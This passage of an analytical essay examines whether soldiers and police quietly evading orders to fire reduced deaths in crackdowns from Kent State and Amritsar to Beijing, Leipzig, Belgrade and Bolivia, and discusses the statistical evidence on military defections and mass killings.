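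More lives may have depended on what happened after the volley. Lewis and Hensley have little doubt that the Guard would have fired again, and killed many more, if the enraged students had attacked. Canterbury insisted that the students leave, professors and other members of the university begged them to go, and after about twenty minutes they did. Because there was no second volley, we don't know how many guardsmen would have fired high in one.

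### Was anybody disobeying?

The Harvard Crimson reports that the Scranton Commission concluded that the weight of the evidence was against an order to fire. In Kent State University's *Ohio National Guard Press Conferences*, Canterbury says he does not know where the first shot came from. Several guardsmen later said they had heard some kind of command. In 2010 two audio analysts, Stuart Allen and Tom Owen, concluded from a student's tape of the shooting that someone had given a command, but the FBI found the voices on the tape unintelligible. Some writers believe that certain guardsmen agreed on the practice field to shoot when they reached the top of the hill. Lewis and Hensley note that others who blame the Guard find too little evidence of such an agreement.

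If nobody gave an order to fire, perfect obedience would have killed no one. The four deaths would have come from men who exceeded their instructions. The men who shot into the air would also have been firing without authorisation, though less harmfully, so they were not evading an order. In that case the table measures restraint among shooters, and hidden non-compliance prevented no deaths.

The men may also have been ordered to fire into the air, or at least believed they had been. According to the Justice Department summary, most of those who fired said that they had heard others firing or had assumed there was such an order. Officers had told Company C that only one man should fire, and only into the air, but that unit stood elsewhere on the hill and took no part in the killing. The shooters belonged to Company A and Troop G, and it is unclear what instructions they had. If they had the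 same instructions as Company C, the men who fired upwards were closer to obeying than the men who shot students.

The range in the table is therefore an estimate of hidden non-compliance only if somebody ordered the guardsmen to shoot at the students, which the commission thought unlikely. The clearest act of disobedience that day was open and came after the shooting, too late to save anyone. Thomas writes that Private Raymond Silvey stepped out of the ranks in tears, threw down his rifle and declared that he would not take part in any killing.

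### Bloody Sunday and the rules for firing

The Saville Inquiry examined the conduct of individual soldiers in much more detail than the Kent State investigations did, going through the shots fired on Bloody Sunday one by one. The accounts it rejected were false in a different way from the three-shot tally, because hardly any paratroopers claimed to have fired into the air.

The British army's ban on unaimed shots explains at least part of the difference, because it gave even a soldier who had fired high a reason to invent a gunman. At Kent State, the safest claim for a guardsman was that he had fired upwards. Self-reports would therefore tend to overstate restraint in Ohio and hide it in Londonderry, even if soldiers in both places behaved the same way. Disproving a paratrooper's story about a gunman also doesn't show whether he missed a civilian on purpose.

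Casualty rates on Bloody Sunday and at Kent State differ much less than the shooters' testimony. Judging by the testimony alone, nearly all the guardsmen's fire was harmless and the paratroopers withheld none of theirs. Yet the paratroopers killed or injured at most 28 people per hundred rounds, and the guardsmen between 19 and 21. Distance could explain that gap, because most of the Kent State victims were far away.

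### Amritsar and the commander's eye

At Amritsar, Dyer stood with his troops and directed their fire. The Hunter Committee, the official inquiry that questioned him, recorded that the shooting was closely controlled. Lawrence College reports that Dyer had to correct some soldiers for firing into the air, while Captain Briggs saw nobody do it. These accounts could both be true, because the high firing may have lasted for only the first few shots, when Briggs was looking at the crowd.

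The story of Dyer's correction is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Poor aim or ricochets could explain the bullets that reached the upper storeys of nearby houses. The crowd at first believed the firing was a bluff, but that doesn't show that the first shots passed overhead. Students at Kent State thought the Guard was using blanks while live rounds landed around them, and the photographer John Filo saw bullets hitting the ground and still did not take cover.

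If soldiers did fire high at first, it probably made little difference to the toll. If the first 100 of the 1,650 rounds had all gone high before Dyer intervened, q would be 0.06, and the full-compliance toll would be only about 6% above the actual one. To save a large share of the victims, the reluctant soldiers would have had to keep firing high in front of a commander who had just told them to stop.

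Even Dyer's lowest estimate, 200 dead, comes to about twelve deaths per hundred rounds, compared with six or seven at Kent State. His supervision does not explain the whole difference, because each bullet was more likely to hit somebody in the packed garden and the crush added to the deaths, while the students at Kent State had room to scatter.

Dyer still had closer control of the firing than the officers at Kent State. He could notice rifles pointing too high and correct them at once, whereas a captain at Kent State could not be sure where his own driver had fired, even after asking him. The poor control of fire on Blanket Hill, which the Scranton Commission criticised, allowed reluctant guardsmen to shoot over the students and others to shoot at them, apparently without an order. If officers there had controlled the firing as closely as Dyer did, guardsmen would have had less opportunity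 to shoot high on purpose, but the four students would probably have lived.

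## Has quiet evasion by units changed how crackdowns ended?

A ruler cannot watch a division across the capital as closely as Dyer watched his riflemen at Amritsar. If hidden non-compliance has ever decided how a crackdown ended, it was probably because commanders kept whole units from taking part.

The best-known cases ended very differently. In Beijing in 1989, one general refused openly, another commander reportedly pretended that his radio had failed, and the army still cleared Tiananmen Square. In Belgrade in 2000, police commanders secretly promised not to carry out their orders, and the president lost power within two days. To compare such cases, we need to know what superiors ordered, who evaded the order and how, who replaced them, how many people died, and what happened to the regime.

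### Beijing: the general who refused

Students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks when Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided on 17 May 1989 to impose martial law. The next afternoon, Major General Xu Qinxian received orders to bring in the elite 38th Group Army, which he commanded from a base about 90 miles south of Beijing. He objected, and his refusal became famous. The details stayed uncertain until late 2025, when a six-hour recording of his closed trial appeared online.

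Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) is a transcript of Xu's trial. Xu testified that his superiors asked for 15,000 men by 20 May, with ammunition, 200 to 300 armoured vehicles and "other weapons", which they said meant heavy machine guns when he asked. He replied that the protests were a political matter and that the police should be enough. He suggested that if the leaders had to use the field army, they should keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He told the court that the army should carry out the order, but that he personally was unwilling to take part.

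Xu hid none of this from his superiors. He also telephoned the order to the 38th's political commissar, the senior Communist Party officer in its command. He therefore withheld his own services but did not hold back his soldiers. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with obstructing the troops.

The trial evidence makes Xu look less defiant than earlier accounts did. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) reported that Xu told a historian he would rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) points out that Xu's fellow officers persuaded him to change his mind the next day, and that he issued directives on how to prepare. He did not know that he had already lost his post. Yang Shangkun, who had passed the martial law order to the military leadership,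 had decided the night before to remove him.

Xu was on trial and had good reason to play down his refusal, so his own account is somewhat less reliable. But the commissar, whose testimony the prosecution used against Xu, confirmed that Xu had passed the order on.

Xu's refusal seems to have saved nobody from the 38th, the army he had commanded. The military replaced him within hours, more than two weeks before the killing began. The 38th tried to enter Beijing without him on 20 May. Residents blocked it, as they blocked other columns, and commanders pulled the troops back and spent about ten days indoctrinating them. On the night of 3 June the 38th went in again. Wang Yongli, who was riding with it, told Jacobs and Buckley that the soldiers first shot into the air and later aimed at the crowds.

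Xu's refusal may even have increased the death toll. Officers of the 38th Army had to assemble, condemn their former commander and pledge unyielding obedience. In Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion*, Xu's driver, Liu Jianguo, says that the army's other leaders feared for their medals and their futures, and that its new leadership then carried out the crackdown "with particular resolve". Liu is a weak witness on this point. He had no important task during the operation, and he remembers officers bringing the plan to Xu's hospital room, but Xu and the prosecution's witnesses agreed that Xu received the order at headquarters.

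There is better evidence that Xu's refusal alarmed the leadership. Jacobs and Buckley report that it increased fears of a split in the military and prompted party elders to mobilise between 180,000 and 250,000 troops. The refusal also frightened ordinary soldiers. Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in the 39th Group Army, took a semi-automatic rifle and extra ammunition into Beijing because he feared having to fight the 38th. More troops, ammunition and fear make a crackdown more dangerous for the crowd, though nobody can say how many deaths they added in Beijing.

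### Beijing: the division that went silent

One of the clearest reports of hidden non-compliance by a whole unit concerns Li's own division, the 116th, which had orders to push through to Tiananmen Square. Li says that its commander, Xu Feng, learned of the bloodshed and kept his troops in the eastern suburbs, where there was less unrest, while pretending that the radio had malfunctioned. Li remembers frantic calls asking where the division was.

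The story comes from one man, 25 years after the event, and a radar operator would not necessarily know what his commander had told headquarters or why. But Li's memory of the calls supports the story, because if they came through, at least the receiver was working.

The 116th Division's absence may have saved lives, even though it did not save the protest. No account names a unit that went in its place, and the leaders hardly needed one because so many other troops were already heading for the square. Those troops could crush the protest without anyone taking the 116th's route, so they may have killed few of the people the division would have shot.

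A rough estimate of the lives saved assumes that the division had 10,000 men, which is a guess, and would have killed at the same average rate as the rest of the force. If 1,000 civilians died, near the upper end of the estimates that Jacobs and Buckley give, its absence saved 40 to 60 people. If 300 died, it saved 13 to 18. These figures could be far off, because the killing was concentrated in certain districts. A division in the quieter east might have reached the square without shooting anyone, or it might have had to fight its way in as the 38th did.

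This calculation also depends on the 116th having had orders to kill, and it is unclear what orders any unit had. Former soldiers said they were to take the square "at any cost". According to Wu Renhua, a scholar who took part in the protests, Chinese leaders approved live fire around 9:30 or 10 that night. Officers passed the directive down orally, it probably did not reach every unit, and it did not specify whether to shoot into the air or into the crowd. Buckley told PRI that he never found any operational orders on the use of weapons.

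Soldiers who fired into the air that night may have been obeying orders, while those who fired into a crowd may have been exceeding them. Wang Yongli said of the 38th that "no one said to shoot". There may have been no order specific enough to comply with, in which case the death toll in Beijing under full compliance is undefined.

The vague orders may have been a kind of evasion. Jacobs and Buckley found that few in the military wanted direct responsibility for the decision to fire. An officer who passes on a vague order can later deny having told anyone to kill. This evasion did not protect the crowd, since it left frightened soldiers, who had no tear gas or shields, to decide for themselves what to do. Buckley thinks it plausible that the lack of instructions made some of the violence worse.

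### East Germany, October 1989

Four months later, East Germany's leaders faced mass protests of their own. Egon Krenz, the security chief of the ruling party's Politburo, had praised the Chinese crackdown in June. The regime wanted to end the weekly demonstrations in Leipzig "once and for all" on Monday 9 October and openly threatened to use firearms, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*. At least 70,000 people marched anyway, and the security forces let them pass.

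One explanation is that the secret police, the Stasi, had already begun to ignore orders. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) reports in a footnote that on 8 October the party leader, Erich Honecker, and the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, ordered the Stasi to carry out "Plan X", which meant declaring a state of emergency and detaining large numbers of people indefinitely. Local Stasi offices ignored Mielke's directive to begin the arrests.

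If this is right, quiet evasion on a national scale may have kept thousands of people out of detention. But the footnote relies on a single book, and archival descriptions of two instructions from the same day are milder. Stasi-Mediathek's *Anweisung Mielkes zur konsequenten Zurückdrängung aller gegen das DDR-Regime gerichteten Handlungen* says Mielke told the heads of Stasi units to prepare for harder confrontations. According to Stasi-Mediathek, Honecker told regional party chiefs to decide on measures to prevent further "riots" from the outset. A local office could have followed both instructions without arresting anybody. There may have been a separate, firmer order, but without its text it is hard to tell whether the offices disobeyed or did the minimum.

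They may also have misjudged the situation. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) attributes much of the Stasi's failure to ideological blinkers it shared with the party. Even during the revolution, the Stasi believed that presenting party policies vigorously could cure popular discontent. An officer who believed that would have seen less need for mass arrests, and his inaction would look like deliberate stalling.

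The events in Leipzig itself are better documented, but they look less like hidden disobedience. About 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reports that the police had live ammunition. The plan was to break up the march at the central railway station. As the crowd approached, the city's police chief suggested retreat, and Honecker could not be reached in Berlin. Chronik der Mauer, a German history site on the Berlin Wall, recounts that Helmut Hackenberg, who headed the party's local command staff, ordered the forces to take no active measures unless the marchers attacked. He also telephoned Krenz to ask whether to break up the march as planned, but Krenz approved the peaceful course only after the march had begun, when events had already settled the question.

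The policemen who held their fire in Leipzig were therefore obeying Hackenberg. He openly asked Berlin for a decision, but did not carry out the plan while he waited. He may have delayed on purpose, or he may not have wanted to take responsibility for a massacre without his superiors' backing. The effect was the same either way, because the march took only a short time to pass the station.

He may also have had little choice. Karl-Heinz Wagner, the interior ministry's chief of staff, concluded that there was no way to push the crowd off the ring road. Marchers outnumbered the security forces by about nine to one, which explains why a commander with no answer from Berlin would choose to wait. It doesn't by itself explain why nobody died, because the security forces could still have opened fire.

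West German television carried news of the march, and protests soon spread across the whole country. In Leipzig, a few hours of indecision by a handful of officials plausibly prevented a massacre and hastened the end of the regime. Leipzig is a much weaker example of soldiers or police secretly disobeying an order to shoot, because that order never reached them.

### Serbia, October 2000

Serbia is the best case for the view that quiet evasion can decide an outcome. President Slobodan Milosevic falsified the result of the 24 September 2000 election, and the opposition gave him until 3 p.m. on 5 October to accept defeat. About 800,000 people came to Belgrade for the deadline, according to *Power and persuasion* (Binnendijk and Marovic, 2006).

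Zoran Djindjic, an opposition leader, said that on the night before the rally the interior minister told four or five police brigade commanders, who controlled thousands of men, that force, including explosives and firearms, would be used the next day to keep convoys of protesters out of the capital. DW reports that Milosevic ordered the police to shoot into the crowd and the army to attack it from the air.

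Police commanders who openly said they would not act against protesters lost their jobs immediately. Colonel Zivko Trajkovic, the head of the special anti-terrorist unit, was removed a week before the rally and sent to a small town in the south. Other commanders kept quiet in public and privately told the opposition, as Djindjic recalled, "we will receive orders, but don't worry, we will not execute them". On 4 October, hundreds of policemen had already ignored an order to disperse a growing crowd at the Kolubara coal mines, where 7,000 miners were on strike and people were arriving from nearby towns to defend them.

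Milosevic had few replacements. The opposition worried most about the Red Berets, a special unit implicated in war crimes, but the unit had only about 300 men. It could have killed many people, but Binnendijk and Marovic argue that it could not have dispersed such a crowd without firing on it. The army moved troops to the outskirts of Belgrade and never seriously tried to reach the centre.

Some army officers evaded orders by disappearing. Ivan Marovic, whom the army had drafted in September, writes that all the officers in his unit had disappeared by the end of 5 October. Waging Nonviolence's *Trapped inside the military the day Milosevic fell* (2013), a conscript's memoir, describes a similar disappearance but places it that morning, when the first convoys were just setting out. The timing matters because officers who left in the evening may just have waited to see who would win, rather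 than taking a risk that morning before anyone knew.

The regime discovered its weakness too late to do much about it. On the day, the interior minister gave orders by telephone while taking instructions from Milosevic on another line. *Tear Gas from the Skies* (Bujosevic and Radovanovic, 2003) recounts that he thought of using helicopters only after parliament had fallen. By then some of the police who had been firing tear gas had thrown away their helmets and joined the protest. The Independent carried unconfirmed reports of two deaths in the clashes.

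The formula for the full-compliance toll is of little help here, because when nearly everybody evades, the observed toll is almost no guide to how many lives they saved. With two deaths, the withheld share would be 0.96 if full obedience would have killed 50 people, and 0.9996 if it would have killed 5,000. The evasion probably saved many lives, since the orders that Djindjic described involved using explosives against crowded roads.

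There are reasons to be cautious about these accounts. Djindjic told his story in a magazine interview a few weeks after his side had won, when any police commander would have wanted to be remembered as a secret ally. Marovic was a member of Otpor, the youth movement whose strategy he and Binnendijk credit with winning over the police. But Djindjic also admitted that he had not fully believed the commanders' promises, which he would have been less likely to say if he were inventing a triumph. And the police at Kolubara ignored their orders before anyone knew which side would win.

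It is harder to settle whether hidden evasion or open defection brought Milosevic down. Commanders quietly kept their units from stopping the convoys, and police who openly changed sides let the crowd take the parliament building. The evasion came first and probably made the defections safer, since police are more likely to join a crowd when nobody behind them is shooting.

### Manila in 1986 and Kyiv in 2004

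The uprising in Manila in February 1986 began when some troops openly turned against President Ferdinand Marcos after a disputed election. Civilians surrounded these troops to protect them from attack. Martin (2021) reports in *Military-protester relations* that soldiers and pilots still loyal to Marcos refused to attack the protesters. More soldiers defected as the days passed, and Marcos fled the country.

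Some accounts also say marine officers delayed carrying out an order to shell the rebels' camp. This would be a near-perfect example of hidden non-compliance, because an artillery officer can spend a long time preparing to fire without openly refusing. But Martin's summary of the uprising includes only the refusals, so the story should count as unconfirmed. Even if it is true, the effect of a few gunners stalling would be hard to separate from the effects of a million people in the streets and a growing rebel army.

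Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004 shows how secret promises can support an open threat. Retired officers working for the opposition had quietly contacted serving ones, and Binnendijk and Marovic describe informal agreements in which mid-ranking army officers promised not to use force against protesters. When the interior ministry mobilised its troops outside Kyiv on 28 November and issued live ammunition, the army's chief of staff phoned the ministry. He threatened to put unarmed soldiers between those troops and the crowd, and the troops did not attack.

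President Leonid Kuchma's government had replacements available, since over 15,000 interior ministry troops had assembled in or near the city that week. It abandoned the attempted crackdown because other security services openly opposed the plan. If the army had only stalled, the interior ministry could have gone ahead without it.

### Armies that partly obey

Armies often obey only in part. The political scientist David Pion-Berlin describes in Political Violence at a Glance how armies in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru deployed when the president ordered it, then adjusted their tactics to avoid hurting people. Commanders put police on the front line and moved soldiers to the rear, or assigned soldiers to guard roads and shopping districts. In Ecuador, some troops were unarmed when they faced protesters. The soldiers avoided a confrontation even though demonstrators injured 80 servicemen and captured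 255.

Such an army might be said to follow the letter of an order but not the spirit, although Pion-Berlin puts it the other way round. A president who wants a protest crushed and gets soldiers guarding shops has the deployment he asked for, but it doesn't serve his purpose. He can see where the soldiers are, so their behaviour is not hidden in the way a faked radio failure is. But when he has told the army to use any means it likes, he will struggle to prove that its choice was disobedient.

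This middle path is probably much more common than dramatic refusals, because it exposes officers to less danger. They avoid punishment for insubordination now and prosecution for killings later, which Pion-Berlin found was one of their motives. The effect on the death toll is less certain, because the police who replace soldiers on the front line may offset the army's restraint with their own violence. Pion-Berlin acknowledges that police often violate human rights too, but considers soldiers more dangerous because they have heavier weapons. If so, replacing soldiers with police saves some lives, but fewer than the army's restraint would suggest.

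*Staying Quartered*, by Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham (2014), examines ten twenty-first-century uprisings in which a president facing huge crowds called on the army as a last resort. The army stayed in barracks in seven of them, including Serbia in 2000, and the president fell in all seven. It obeyed in the other three, which included Iran in 2009 and Bahrain in 2011, where the rulers stayed in power.

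This does not prove that the armies' inaction decided the result. Officers who expect a president to fall have a reason to stay in barracks, so the president's weakness could have caused both the inaction and the fall. Some participants in the Orange Revolution suspected Ukraine's intelligence service of hedging in this way. The study also does not compare death tolls, or separate armies that openly refused the president from armies that made excuses. In Bolivia, the third country where the army obeyed, the president still fell.

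### Bolivia: obedience that did not save the president

Police and soldiers killed 101 people during the second term of Bolivian President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada (August 2002 to October 2003). *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?* (Bjork-James, 2024) shows that the government still gave way in the three deadliest conflicts. It conceded to a pensioners' strike in January 2003 and to protests against a new tax in February. Later that year it faced the "Gas War", a campaign of road blockades against gas privatisation and for greater Indigenous rights.

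The army did what the president wanted in the Gas War. Soldiers who had come to break up blockades shot five civilians on 20 September and killed 53 more between 9 and 16 October. The protesters kept rebuilding and extending their blockades. The vice president publicly distanced himself from the government, over 1,500 people joined a hunger strike to demand the president's resignation, and the president fled the country on 17 October.

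At least one soldier, a conscript, refused to shoot civilians and was shot dead for it. Soldiers who saw or heard of this had a strong reason to fire high and keep quiet rather than refuse openly, so some may have secretly held back in an army that Pion-Berlin and colleagues classify as obedient. If they did, dozens of people were still killed.

The tax protests in February 2003 show the danger of open mutiny. Police in high-profile units sided with the protesters and confronted the army near the presidential palace. Ten policemen and five soldiers died in the fighting, out of the 35 deaths that Bjork-James counts in the conflict. Quiet evasion avoids this risk because a unit that reports a broken radio does not confront loyal troops.

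Deadly repression often failed in Bolivia. Bjork-James examined conflicts there from 1982 to 2019 in which at least three people died, and found that movements facing deadly repression won their demands in 57–58% of cases. But killing sometimes worked. In November 2019, the campaign to bring back the ousted president Evo Morales collapsed after security forces killed 21 people in two massacres, at Sacaba and Senkata. Bjork-James suggests that when two large political camps are already mobilised against each other, even one-sided killing may not cause enough outrage to backfire on the government.

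Sánchez de Lozada's forces in Bolivia obeyed, and he still fell within weeks. Honecker and Milosevic might also have fallen if their forces had carried out massacres in Leipzig and Belgrade, only with many more dead. In that case, the officials who stalled saved lives but did not change whether the regimes fell. Obedience might instead have kept both men in power, since the Chinese leadership killed hundreds of people and survived. We can't observe what would have happened without the stalling, so we can be more confident that it prevented deaths than that it brought down a government.

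### What separates the cases

The table compares the cases on how many people evaded, who could have replaced them, and how long the government had to find replacements.

| Case | Who held back | Possible replacements | Time to replace them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 38th Group Army | Its commander, openly | A new commander for the same troops | About two weeks | The army fired on crowds and the regime survived |
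| Beijing, 116th Division | One division, covertly | Many units already on the move | Hours | The division stayed out of the violence and the regime survived |
| Leipzig | Local officials who waited for Berlin | None identified | Hours at most | Nobody died and the regime soon collapsed |
| Belgrade | Several police commanders covertly, much of the army passively | About 300 men of a special unit | Hours | Two reported deaths, and the president fell |
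| Manila | Loyal soldiers and pilots, probably openly | Fewer each day, as more troops defected | Days | The president fled |
| Bolivia, October 2003 | One conscript, openly | Not needed | Weeks | At least 59 killed by security forces, and the president fled |

The number of evaders mattered less than the number of willing units that remained. In Beijing, seven senior military figures signed a petition against using the army, and Torigian calls it an enduring puzzle that Deng got his way when so many in the military and party leadership did not want violence. But nearly all the units he needed moved when told to, and he could have lost several more divisions and still taken the square. Milosevic, by contrast, was already short of willing men when the crowds arrived, so each commander who stalled made a noticeable difference.

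Time pressure seems to have mattered at least as much. Deng's first attempt to bring in troops failed completely, but the students were still in the square two weeks later, so he could try again. In Leipzig the march would pass the station that evening, and in Belgrade the crowd was taking government buildings by the afternoon. A delay of a few hours therefore had the same effect as a refusal in those two cities, but achieved very little in Beijing in May.

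Concealment helped most by keeping commanders in their posts. Xu Qinxian objected openly 16 days before the killing began, and Trajkovic was out of his post a week before the Belgrade rally, so both governments had ample time to put someone else in charge. Xu Feng and the silent Serbian commanders still controlled their units at the decisive moment because their superiors did not know they needed replacing. A commander who wants to keep his unit from shooting therefore does better to accept the order and not carry it out than to announce his refusal in advance.

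Someone who evades orders without telling anyone cannot know whether others will do the same. In Serbia and Ukraine, opposition leaders avoided this problem by talking secretly to several commanders, and could use what they heard to plan. In Beijing, nobody seems to have connected Xu Feng with other reluctant officers. Rumours of disloyal units spread without reliable information to support them, and soldiers responded by arming themselves against each other.

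Crowd size may explain much of this more simply. Commanders in Belgrade, Manila and Leipzig faced enormous crowds and could reasonably expect the regime to lose, which would have encouraged them to stall. The crowds would also have weakened the regime directly. Crowd size can't be the whole explanation, because tens of thousands of Beijing residents stopped the army in May but failed to stop it in June. But with only six cases, all famous partly because of how they ended, nobody can separate the effect of crowd size from the effects of replacements and time.

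The sample probably leaves out most quiet evasion, because historians have little reason to study evasion that didn't change how the crackdown ended. We know about the 116th Division only because one of its soldiers moved to Australia and talked to reporters. Evasion that didn't change the outcome is therefore likely to be much more common than these cases suggest, and some of it may have saved a few dozen people at a time without anyone recording it.

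## Do uprisings with disobedient troops suffer fewer mass killings?

Mass killings are much rarer in uprisings where soldiers openly break with the government. This finding comes from data on hundreds of uprisings, so it is less affected by selection bias than the case studies, which historians chose partly because of how they ended. But the data cover only open defection, so they can't show whether soldiers who secretly aim over people's heads have the same effect. They also don't count killings that were avoided because a ruler expected his troops to refuse and never gave the order.

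### Mass killings in 308 uprisings

*Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) compares 308 uprisings between 1955 and 2013 that aimed to overthrow a national leader, secede, win independence from a colonial power or expel a foreign army. It defines a mass killing as a sustained event in which forces led or directed by the government intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians. Killings that a ruler delegates to militias also count.

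| Main method of the uprising | Uprisings | With a mass killing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 173 | 40 | 23% |
| Violent | 135 | 92 | 68% |
| All | 308 | 132 | 43% |

Nonviolent movements might arise in milder countries. To allow for this, Perkoski and Chenoweth ran logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor changes the odds of an event when the other factors stay the same. They included regime type, population size, discrimination against minorities, recent coup attempts, recent mass killings, the movement's goals, foreign support and military defections. Nonviolent uprisings were still about a third as likely as violent ones to suffer a mass killing. When a nonviolent movement also won military defections, the odds were as much as 88% lower.

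They then fitted a model with the same factors to data from 1970 to 1999, used it to predict mass killings from 2000 to 2013, and removed one factor at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. A mass killing in the previous five years was the most useful predictor, followed by rule by a party and then foreign support for the movement alone. The combination of a nonviolent campaign and military defections ranked ninth.

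This test guards against a model that fits old data by luck, but it cannot show what causes mass killings. Perkoski and Chenoweth warn readers not to infer causality, and add that the factors may precede a mass killing or occur at the same time. If an army splits in the same month that the government decides whether to shoot, the split would do little to help predict a mass killing.

### From odds to probability

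The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Of the 173 nonviolent campaigns, 40 suffered a mass killing and 133 did not, so the odds were 40/133, or 0.30. Cutting those odds by 88% leaves 0.036. On these figures, defections would lower the probability of a mass killing from about 23% to about 3.5%.

That calculation is only illustrative, because the 23% baseline includes the campaigns that had defections, so the risk in campaigns without them must have been higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that a third of the nonviolent campaigns had defections. For there to be 40 mass killings in total and 88% lower odds with defections, the risk would have to be about 32% without defections (37 mass killings in 115 campaigns) and 5% with them (3 in 58).

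With so few cases, small changes in classification matter. In the same example, moving two of the campaigns that suffered mass killings from the group without defections to the group with defections would shrink the difference in odds from 88% to 80%. A historian could easily have reason to do this, since it is often debatable whether a few deserting units count as a military defection.

It is also unclear which campaigns the 88% reduction is measured against. Perkoski and Chenoweth say defections amplify the effect of nonviolence, which suggests a comparison with nonviolent campaigns that had no defections. But their ranking of predictors treats "nonviolent campaign with military defections" as a single factor, so the comparison could be with violent uprisings. The odds of a mass killing in violent uprisings were 92/43, or 2.1. An 88% cut would bring them to 0.26, a probability of 20%, which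 is barely below the 23% for nonviolent campaigns as a whole. In that case, defections added little to the protection that came with nonviolence. The first reading fits the wording better, but the second can't be ruled out.

### Did the defections prevent the killings?

As with the armies that stayed in barracks, a regime's weakness could explain both the defections and the absence of a mass killing. This alone could produce most of the association. Imagine 200 regimes facing nonviolent uprisings. Half are already collapsing, and 5% of these commit a mass killing. The other half are secure, and 40% of these do. Now suppose that defection makes no difference to the killing in either group, but that soldiers defect from 80 of the collapsing regimes and only 10 of the secure ones:

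| | Regimes | Mass killings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With defections | 90 | 8 | 9% |
| Without defections | 110 | 37 | 34% |

The odds of a mass killing are 81% lower where soldiers defected, even though no defection prevented one. A regression could remove this false effect if it included a good measure of how close each regime was to collapse. Regime type and population are poor substitutes because they hardly change from month to month, while a regime can go from secure to collapsing within a week.

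The length of an uprising could distort the comparison in a similar way. In *A long walk to freedom?*, Williamson (2018) analysed 250 violent and nonviolent uprisings between 1945 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns become less likely to win defections as they go on. Longer campaigns also give a government more time to kill 1,000 people. Short campaigns would therefore tend to combine defections with few deaths, even if neither caused the other. Perkoski and Chenoweth similarly note that nonviolent uprisings end about three times faster than violent ones, which leaves less time for a massacre.

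A statistical study summarised in Peace Science Digest found that security forces divided into specialised branches were less likely to defect during an uprising, especially in countries with a low risk of a coup. If specialised forces are also better at controlling crowds without massacres, or better at carrying out massacres, this difference in organisation will distort any comparison between forces that defected and forces that stayed loyal.

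Another bias makes defection look less protective than it was, because massacres can cause defections. Perkoski and Chenoweth expect high rates of defection when leaders order violence against unarmed people. Some uprisings will therefore have both a mass killing and a defection because soldiers left in disgust after the shooting.

The results for foreign support show why these figures are hard to interpret. Perkoski and Chenoweth found that a mass killing was nearly 25 times as likely when only the dissidents had the backing of a foreign state. That backing may well provoke governments, but foreign states may also choose to help movements whose governments are already killing people or seem about to. The same uncertainty about cause applies to the association with defections, which is smaller, a factor of about eight.

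Even so, defections probably have some effect. In Manila in 1986, each unit that changed sides left Marcos with one fewer to send against the crowd. The effect is probably large in some uprisings and zero in many others, and an average of 88% does not distinguish between them.

### Why the result does not measure hidden non-compliance

Researchers can record a defection if soldiers announced it or reporters saw them join the crowd. They therefore compare armies that visibly split with armies that seemed to hold together, and the second group includes armies whose soldiers disobeyed without being noticed.

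Perkoski and Chenoweth nevertheless advise movements to encourage "deliberate inefficiency in implementing orders" instead of outright defection. They also suggest that officers who are ordered to kill ask for the order in writing. Both ideas are sensible, and the second is clever because it lets officers delay the killing without refusing the order. But the 88% is not evidence for either. Open defection takes a unit away from the ruler, encourages other units to follow and shows protesters that they are winning, whereas quiet inefficiency only makes the unit less useful to the ruler.

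The threshold of 1,000 deaths can also hide large reductions in the death toll. Suppose that soldiers secretly withhold 30% of the killing in every crackdown and nobody makes up for it. A crackdown that would have killed 900 people kills 630, and one that would have killed 5,000 kills 3,500, but neither changes category in the data. Only crackdowns that would have killed between 1,000 and about 1,430 people drop out of the mass-killing category. Perkoski and Chenoweth cite 2,019 deaths in Syria between March and August 2011, while the uprising was still mainly nonviolent. If Syrian soldiers were already withholding 30% of the killing, about 2,900 people would have died under full obedience, and Syria's entry would be the same.

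Most crackdowns with detailed evidence had death tolls far below the threshold for a mass killing. Kent State, Bloody Sunday and Bolivia's Gas War would not count as mass killings whether or not troops held back. Estimates of the deaths in Beijing in 1989 range from a few hundred to several thousand, so whether that crackdown counts depends on the estimate used.

### What protest datasets record

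Datasets on individual protests have no minimum death toll, so they include crackdowns that killed one person or nobody. The Mass Mobilization Project covers more than 10,000 protests against governments in 162 countries between 1990 and 2018. Its coders search mainly four large American and British newspapers for reports of gatherings of at least 50 people, and add regional sources and wire reports when those newspapers have too few articles. They record up to seven kinds of government response: accommodation, arrests, beatings, crowd dispersal, ignoring the protest, shootings and killings.

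*Mass Mobilization Data Project Codebook and User's Manual* (Clark and Regan, 2015) lists shootings and killings as separate categories, so a researcher could count the protests at which security forces fired and nobody died. A high share of such protests would not by itself show that soldiers were deliberately firing high, because officers may have ordered warning shots, or the soldiers may have fired a few rounds and missed. Coders record whether the government killed protesters, without judging whether it meant to. The codebook has no variable for the order, for disobedience or for the number of dead.

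Clark and Regan acknowledge that coders enter "ignore" both when the government did nothing and when newspapers did not report what it did, though they think the government usually did nothing. If a unit was ordered to attack and deliberately arrived too late, the response would also be coded as "ignore", and the government would seem to have tolerated the protest.

NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes) is a family of datasets that Chenoweth began. *Days of Rage*, by Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis, introduced a version with over 100,000 observations of daily events in 21 countries between 1991 and 2012, drawn from reports by the news agency Agence France-Presse. This version rates the government's response on a seven-level scale, from full concessions to physical repression with intent to kill, and includes the numbers of dead and injured where the reports give them.

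The category for intent could hide soldiers' restraint completely, because a coder has to judge intent from a news report of what happened. If soldiers have orders to kill and secretly fire over the crowd, the news agency is likely to report warning shots, and the coder is likely to choose a milder level. The soldiers' disobedience then appears in the data as the government's moderation. Detecting it would require comparing the response with the order, which journalists at a protest rarely see.

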